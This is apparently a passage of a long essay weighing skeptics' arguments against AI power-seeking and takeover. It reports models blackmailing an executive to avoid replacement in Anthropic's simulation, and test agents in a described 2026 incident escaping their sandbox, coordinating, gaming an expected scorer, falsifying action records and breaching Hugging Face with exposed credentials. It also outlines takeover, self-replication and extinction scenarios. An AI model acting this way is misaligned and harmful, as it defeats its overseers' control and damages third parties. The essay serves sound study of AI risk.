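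Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticized a different argument in their 2024 essay "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom". According to that argument, training will probably produce a deceptive system, because a system with almost any goal might behave well in training so that it could pursue the goal later, while far fewer goals would lead to honest good behaviour. Belrose and Pope answer that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn anything general. Suppose a network has learned to answer yes or no about a thousand photographs and now sees ten new ones. It could answer in 1,024 ways that are all consistent with the training examples, but only one is right for every new photograph. If each way were equally likely, the network would have about a 0.1% chance of success, yet real networks often succeed because training does not choose at random among everything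 that fits the examples.

This refutes the simple count but does not show that training produces the goals developers want. Networks generalize well partly because training favours simple patterns, and a harmful goal might also be simple. "Do what the user wants" and "do whatever gets a high score" lead to the same behaviour wherever the scoring is accurate, and a model could learn either. Researchers have to run experiments to find out which one it has learned.

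The danger also does not require most systems to seek power, and Carlsmith's premise refers only to some of them. If companies ran 1,000 long projects and the agent in each had an independent 0.1% chance of making a serious attempt to gain power, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000). Real agents are not independent, because thousands of copies of one model share the same faults, so there might be no attempts or many at once.

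## What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026 and how skeptics read it

Since 2025, there has been direct evidence of how trained models behave when power would be useful to them. It comes from experiments in simulated companies and from agents that broke into real computer systems during developers' tests.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment on 16 models from several developers. Each model played an assistant with access to a fictional company's email. In the best-known version, the emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon with one that had different goals, and that he was having an affair. Anthropic counted how often the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

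Anthropic then tested a version of the scenario in which the replacement would share the model's goals, and some models still resorted to blackmail. Instrumental convergence does not explain this, because being replaced by a model with the same goals would not threaten those goals. The models may have valued their own survival, or they may have been continuing a familiar kind of story about a threatened machine.

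*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces some of Anthropic's conclusions from an experiment on AI models. Models from every major provider in the experiment showed at least some willingness to commit acts such as blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning" but knew of no such case in real use.

### The comparison with ape language

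*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research of this kind with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting his signs, and funding for the field collapsed.

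Summerfield and his colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute think research on scheming AI has similar faults. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and a clear theory, and describes models in unduly human terms. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

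Summerfield and colleagues give shutdown experiments as an example of research that lacks a control. In some of these experiments, researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as it can and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps working. As a control, Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better. If the model wavers just as often, the shutdown experiment has measured how models handle conflicting instructions and provides little evidence about whether they resist being switched off.

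Some skeptics object that the blackmail scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure, as Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material. They argue that the scenario therefore can't show how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use. They also compare a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster reveals little about how he behaves offstage.

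Anthropic had a partial answer to this last point. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was being tested. If the model had merely been acting out a scene, one would expect more blackmail when it stated that it was being tested. But Anthropic did not control which belief the model expressed, so something else may explain the difference.

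Researchers can also defend anecdotes by arguing that a single case proves a model is capable of something dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues anticipated this argument and replied with a comparison to tennis, where only a pattern of wrong calls by a player can show that he is cheating. They added that a capability is much less worrying without an inclination to use it, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.

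The criticism is a good reason not to treat 96% as a forecast, but the experiment still showed that safety training had not reliably prevented blackmail under pressure. The field lacked a case that nobody had scripted.

### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

One such case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to use a particular security flaw to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

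Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898. The report and METR's separate investigation give this sequence of events:

- **May.** Agents in training began to leave notes for one another on a shared internal service. The first, on 12 May, asked for a missing file.
- **26 June to 4 July.** Agents in an earlier ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
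- **5 to 7 July.** After the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes they had used and then resumed testing.
- **8 and 9 July.** Agents found a new way to exchange messages, and another way onto the internet.
- **10 July.** An agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and shared them. Users had exposed them online.
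- **11 July.** Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of the production systems that process datasets and copied four private code repositories.
- **12 and 13 July.** Many agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest.
- **20 July.** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in four days earlier.

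METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand.

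About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents recruited each other, and a few became coordinators that assigned work to hundreds of others.

### What the agents were trying to find out

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the check they expected.

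METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, and that stealing answers mattered less. OpenAI's report gives a different emphasis and describes the agents as looking for solutions. The two motives often occurred together. METR classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning as they joined at the peak of the attack:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
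|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

These counts are rough because METR had AI agents do most of the analysis and did not have time to check this part in detail. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had presented a misleading picture.

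The records make it hard to believe Fortune's (2026) suggestion, made in late July before METR's investigation, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to join because it considered the activity malicious. When one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a second rejected the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But such objections rarely stopped the agents. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

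The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. The agents' reasoning was almost always about deceiving the automated scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs that they intended to deceive people.

### Other incidents in 2026

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), a malicious software package made by one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

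The UK AI Security Institute measured how often such behaviour occurs in a simulation. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Astra, without OpenAI's hacking safeguards, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%. These percentages are closer than a single striking story to the evidence Summerfield and his colleagues had asked for, though they apply only to that simulation.

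### LeCun's reading

LeCun told Fortune in an interview published on 1 October 2026 that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents. *Yann LeCun calls Anthropic’s Dario Amodei ‘deluded’, Fortune reports* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling them "totally preventable". He said the agents were "doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do" and blamed sandboxes (isolated test environments) that were "leaky and horribly designed". He also said many AI laboratories lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

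He is largely right that OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's own account of several signals the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Still, agents got around the July repairs within two days by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A developer that relies on a sandbox to contain agents skilled at hacking has to find such flaws before the agents do.

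LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is wrong if it refers to the agents' instructions. Those instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and OpenAI described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The claim is more plausible if it means that the agents pursued a passing score, as they were trained to do. But then they resemble Stuart Russell's coffee robot, which LeCun dismissed as an example in 2019 because he expected people to build in safeguards. His low opinion of the laboratories' security in 2026 makes that expectation harder to accept.

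The British tests also suggest that leaky sandboxes are only part of the explanation. The tests took place entirely in simulation, so Astra did not need a leak to attack targets outside its task. A better sandbox limits the damage such an agent can do but does not change what it attempts.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one. LeCun and the investigator could both be right about the facts, since a preventable accident can still reveal something dangerous about the AI involved.

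### A wish for power, a means to an end, or misuse of access

People who argue about these incidents often conflate three claims. An agent might want power for its own sake. It might seek power because power would help with whatever task it has. Or it might misuse access it comes across out of a habit learned in training, without any plan to gain power.

The Hugging Face records contain little evidence that the agents wanted power. Agents repeatedly volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. One had to accept what another agent called "permadeath". This behavior is hard to reconcile with the survival drive that Zador and LeCun say people wrongly attribute to machines. A leading coordinator also seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after other agents found no link between its servers and their target programs,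 although METR could not rule out that the coordinator's run had ended.

The evidence that the agents sought power as a means is much stronger. Two thirds of those in METR's sample sought infrastructure or credentials in general, and many had no clear plan for how these would help. Over several days the agents collected internet access, administrator rights and shared tools, which would be useful for almost any task. Instrumental convergence predicts this behaviour. Gallow's objection that power may not be worth what an agent gives up to get it is weak here, because agents with impossible tasks and large budgets had little to lose.

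Misuse of access explains some of the same facts more simply. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, on a website that gave it no way to set the time. The agent took control of the underlying system, changed the time and received a reward. Training of this kind could produce an agent that tries to exploit any access it comes across without ever considering how power would be useful.

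An agent with such a habit could do a lot of damage, but it would be less likely to work towards control over months or years. Even on the reading most favourable to Carlsmith, the incident falls far short of his fourth premise, which requires more than $1 trillion of damage.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

OpenAI's review also found this behaviour outside hacking tests, which suggests that it is not just a quirk of ExploitGym. Agents had probed or exploited their surroundings during training on unrelated work, including the exercise with the post, a spreadsheet task and a task that needed a protein database. They could not complete any of these tasks in the intended way. In ExploitGym, the 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one of the other 700.

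Researchers could test this with a control in which the same agents get tasks they can solve honestly, with the same openings left in the system. Agents that seek access only when they are stuck would mostly ignore the openings. If they gathered credentials anyway, that would be a sign that they sought power more generally, and if they kept the credentials after finishing, it would begin to look like a wish for power.

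In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of its commercial products. This supports Summerfield and colleagues' point that people can direct a compliant model, and gives LeCun grounds for optimism about engineering. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 attackers, and one capable agent might be enough to find a way in.

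Persistence after correction would be stronger evidence of a settled goal. The new message board of 8 July doesn't show this, because OpenAI had repaired the service without correcting the model. The research model had also trained while agents were using the earlier board, so it may have learned the habit then. A real test would be to train a model to stop, then put it in an unfamiliar setting where unauthorized access was useful and it saw no sign of being watched. OpenAI shut down the research model on 25 July and has announced new training against such behaviour, so the test will have to use the model's successors.

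Agents might also resist people who try to take their access away. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, some agents only noted the revocation or waited for the service to recover. Others returned to OpenAI's internal service and had obtained administrator rights there by 13 July. It is unclear whether they were trying to replace the access they had lost or just continuing with their tasks.

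According to The Decoder, METR has argued that investigations of such incidents should establish whether the agents would have done something worse under other conditions, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. Its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered neither question.

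## Whether an AI that sought power could win it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face collected credentials and administrator rights for days, until the company locked them out. Many skeptics expect any AI's bid for power to end similarly, however determined the AI is. They dispute Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI power-seeking would permanently disempower humanity, to which he gave a 40% probability and the superforecasters gave 5%.

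### Intelligence and power

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Steven Pinker accuses people who fear superintelligence of treating intelligence as magic that can achieve any goal. He argues that knowledge comes from testing ideas against reality, which takes time however fast a machine can think. In his 2016 talk "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", the programmer Maciej Cegłowski uses examples of animals to argue that greater intelligence does not guarantee control. Stephen Hawking was far more intelligent than any cat, but he could not have talked an unwilling one into its carrier. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus, and most of the birds escaped by scattering.

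In Cegłowski's example, Hawking would have struggled to get his cat into a carrier because he was paralyzed, but people who can use their hands do this every day. The emus in Cegłowski's other example survived one badly planned military campaign, but a century earlier hunters and settlers had wiped out the smaller emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island without an army. Cegłowski is right that intelligence is useless without some way of acting on the world, but an AI might find one in robots, money or human helpers.

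The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman offer better evidence in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They cite the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
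| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. The Swedish test could not have shown this, because its highest score, 9, is only two standard deviations above the mean. But the doctors did outscore the people who run companies and the country. Intelligence still seems to help leaders somewhat, since the heads of large firms scored higher than the heads of small ones. Yudkowsky argued that comparing people reveals little about a far more capable machine, and the differences among Swedish men are small compared with those he had in mind.

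Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better technology. On this view, AI can make people more powerful still, provided they control what it can access. The exposed Hugging Face credentials showed that controlling access is harder than it sounds.

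### Long plans in a chaotic world

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at hacking, software engineering and parts of science. These fields consist largely of tasks with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge, where someone can judge the result on its own merits. A long-term goal, such as raising a company's value over ten years, requires a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until the results are known. They think AI will have a much smaller advantage in pursuing goals of this kind.

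Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI with long-term goals would compete against people who have powerful AI tools of their own, not against the unaided people usually imagined. They compare a company run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They doubt that the company run by AI would do much better, because they think the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-range plans.

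If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly 1,000. Measurements a million times as accurate would extend it by about 40 days. In chess, by contrast, an AI can sacrifice its queen because it can work through the possible replies, and nothing outside the board will interfere.

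This is a good argument against an AI winning power through a secret plan with hundreds of steps. But an AI could seek power without such a plan. It could collect money, computers and access to other systems, which would be useful whatever happened, and change its plans as it went. Much of this work consists of the short tasks at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

Their argument about training has held up less well. If a system receives a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a random attempt at a 100-step task will succeed only about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100), so the system has very little to learn from. In 2022 they thought reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games, but developers have since used it to train agents for long tasks. METR's results suggest that those agents are still weaker where success is hard to measure.

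A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* objected that the essay addressed one route to a takeover but neglected two others. One is deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well in training to protect a hidden goal. In that case, some of the short-term tools people relied on for defense might be working against them.

Barak and Edelman had partly anticipated this. They pointed out that GPT-3 could have made its own text very predictable by writing "blah" forever, accepting a few poor predictions at first in exchange for easy ones later. It doesn't, because its training rewarded each prediction separately. Their example is persuasive for a model trained only to predict text, but less so for an agent rewarded for the outcome of a long project, because that agent can gain by accepting early losses.

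### Gradual progress and defensive AI

LeCun told Lex Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would not arrive in a single event. He expected developers to improve it gradually and add safeguards along the way. A comment on Understanding AI quotes a similar prediction that no "singleton", a single agent in control of the world, will emerge.

LeCun had also argued, in a 2019 exchange with Stuart Russell, that a superintelligent machine could be stopped if safeguards failed. He said its size and need for resources would make it vulnerable to physical attack. He also said that a second machine with similar computing power, built only to neutralize the first, would always win because specialized machines beat general ones.

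Specialized chess programs beat general language models at chess, but computer security is less symmetrical because a defender has to protect every system, while an attacker may need only one flaw. Defenders can, however, read their own code and repair it before anyone attacks. Barak and Edelman suggest that AI could help people write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure.

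The defensive AI also has to be trustworthy. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the Hugging Face attack even though copies of that model had taken part in it. Using models from different companies would offer more protection, unless the models had similar faults or cooperated. If LeCun's forecast is right, people would have time to discover such problems, but a sudden burst of AI self-improvement could take that time away.

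### RAND's three scenarios

Even an AI that outwitted everyone would need chips, electricity and repairs. People replace failed parts in data centres and run the power stations, and making advanced chips requires suppliers in many countries. Researchers at RAND, an American national security research organization, took this dependence seriously when they investigated whether AI could cause human extinction.

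In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer describes a project he proposed on whether AI could cause human extinction. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to find such a scenario. The researchers asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

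Vermeer's team first considered nuclear war. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists three ways AI might cause one: a government could include it in launch decisions, it could deceive leaders with false messages or technical data, or it could gain control of weapons through computer networks. But the team thought humanity would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

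Disease was harder to dismiss, and RAND could not rule out that an AI might use it to cause human extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, it would have to kill 99.99995%. The team thought a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after losing the people who kept it running.

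The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases would leave none. An AI would have to organize their production on an industrial scale and hide it from international monitors. According to The Sociable, RAND called this a true extinction threat that might refute its hypothesis, but was unsure how AI would contribute.

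In every scenario, RAND concluded, the AI would need four things:

1. an objective that required human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to conceal what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers.

Vermeer considers it plausible that someone will create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. So his team's work does not rule out extinction caused by AI, though it makes a quick or accidental one look unlikely.

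Taking control is easier than causing extinction in one respect, because an AI could keep the people it needed, as dictators depend on farmers and engineers without letting them govern. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI already in control would have no reason to hurry, and that past genocides needed little technology. This is a fair answer to RAND's point about isolated survivors, but it assumes that the AI has already taken control.

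An AI's dependence on people gives them leverage only if they know what is happening and can act together. That dependence may also shrink as robots improve, and *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments to prepare for this trend. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants rehearsed a response to a "robot insurgency". Their priorities were fast analysis of AI and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand disruption, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

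### Karnofsky's millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, makes the opposing case in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks readers to assume that AI systems want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it, then argues that they could win without being more intelligent than people if they became numerous and rich enough.

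His estimate of their number compares the computing power needed to train an AI with the power needed to run it. He uses figures for an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do remotely, and assumes that it arrives around 2036:

1. Training the AI takes 10^30 arithmetic operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second.
3. The operations used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds.
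4. A year has about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work by one copy, or one year of work by 300 million copies.

That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, and over 100 times the number of active and reserve members of the American armed forces. Karnofsky expects the copies to earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, until there are billions of them.

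The number of copies that can run at once depends on how long training took. If the hardware took a year to perform the 10^30 training operations, it could run about 300 million copies. If it took three months, it would be four times as fast and could run over a billion.

The result also depends heavily on the size of the training run. If a human-level AI needed only 10^27 operations to train, which is closer to the largest runs of the mid-2020s, and each copy still used 10^14 per second, the same division would give about 300,000 copies for a year. If the copies used the chips only a tenth as efficiently as training did, there would be about 30,000, which is still a large workforce but no longer comparable to the population of a country. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July test, though none could do everything a remote worker can.

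Counting copies as people may exaggerate their power in other ways. Copies of one model share its blind spots, so a trick that stops one may stop them all. Adding more copies also helps less on harder problems, as Naam found. At first, the copies would all run on their developer's hardware, which the developer could switch off.

Karnofsky answers that the AIs would behave well until they had a real chance of winning, as rebels often do before a civil war. Meanwhile they could make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work, or pay, deceive or threaten people to get them to buy property where the AIs could operate safely. He doubts that many rival AIs would protect people, because the AIs might side with each other. Keeping the number small might not help either, because one escaped AI could copy itself onto rented computers and face little competition for them.

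Karnofsky calls these details speculative. The events of July 2026 make some of them more believable, because hundreds of agents coordinated an attack for days without anyone at OpenAI stopping them. But those agents did not acquire property, human allies, or any servers that people could not take back. Karnofsky's calculation makes a strong case that AI could supply the labour for a takeover, but it is much less informative about how the AIs would get beyond the reach of people who had noticed them.

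### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could gradually lose influence to AI in a way that avoids most of these obstacles, because no AI has to plan a takeover or even seek power. Companies and governments would hand work and decisions to AI because it was cheaper or better, and those that refused would lose to competitors that did not.

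Economies and governments depend on people. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to care about what people want. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence protects people even when voting and boycotts fail, and that AI could remove it. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

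People could become richer as this happened. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while the share paid in wages falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages would rise by two thirds, but workers would have far less influence over what the economy produced. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worst case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities.

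Some of the lost wages would go to whoever owned the AI, so a few rich people, rather than machines, might end up in power. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the owners might also lose control, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The scenarios also require voters and governments to let the process continue. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have decades to change tax and property laws.

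Gradual disempowerment is therefore a reply to skeptics who think a coup would fail, but not to those who doubt that AI will be able to replace nearly all human work. It also falls outside Carlsmith's argument, which concerns systems that seek power, so someone could reject all six of his premises and still worry about it.

### Breaking into networks and making copies

Researchers have begun to measure some of the abilities an AI would need for a more deliberate takeover. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. In April the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, with a larger budget, had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

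The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for an agent. A real company could disconnect its machines, change its passwords and restore its data from backups. An agent that can take over one such network can cause serious harm, but to gain lasting power it would have to keep control of many networks while their owners fought back.

The same institute's RepliBench (2025) tests whether a model could copy itself without help. Its 65 tasks, in 20 groups, cover skills such as obtaining money and computing power, stealing the file that contains a model, and setting up a copy that keeps running. In 15 of the groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, that fell to nine groups. It struggled with identity checks and with making copies persist. The institute later reported that success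 rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

An AI would have to combine these skills to escape. If that took five steps and each had an independent 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would work about 8% of the time, though a patient AI could try again. After escaping, it would have to earn or steal the money to keep running. Each copy would need about $175,000 a year if its server cost $20 an hour. An AI that replicated would be harder to switch off, but it would still be far from controlling anything else.

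### Persuading people

Barak and Edelman were skeptical that greater intelligence would help an AI manipulate people, and compared the task to talking a dog into giving up a bone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, have since tested AI against skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Their team includes Christopher Summerfield, who has criticized research on scheming AI.

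In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change in a control group that had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
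| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and packed its replies with factual claims. People were poor at noticing which claims were false.

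In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to a professional fundraiser gave about 7 pence more.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

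Barak and Edelman clearly underestimated AI as a persuader. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted more narrowly that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Persuading someone to give a few pence to charity is a weak test of that prediction. An AI that sought power might need to persuade helpers to commit crimes and keep quiet for months while other people warned them, which is far harder than shifting a paid volunteer's opinion for 15 minutes. But an AI that talked to someone every day could keep renewing its influence, and it might need to win over only a few people with the right access.

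### Guiding novices in a laboratory

An AI without robots would also need people to do any physical work, including the laboratory work in RAND's pathogen scenario. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helped beginners with such work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a virus common in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the usual safety filters.

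Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group usually got further through the other procedures. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often suggested wrong genetic sequences or materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

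So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if the odds of completing the core tasks had doubled, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case, and the models they used are now more than a year old.

Still, in mid-2025 an AI that relied on beginners for this work would probably have failed. The trial made the work easier by providing a working laboratory and the necessary materials, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into a complete project. An AI could instead recruit trained biologists, who would be better at spotting its mistakes but also more likely to recognize what it was asking them to make.
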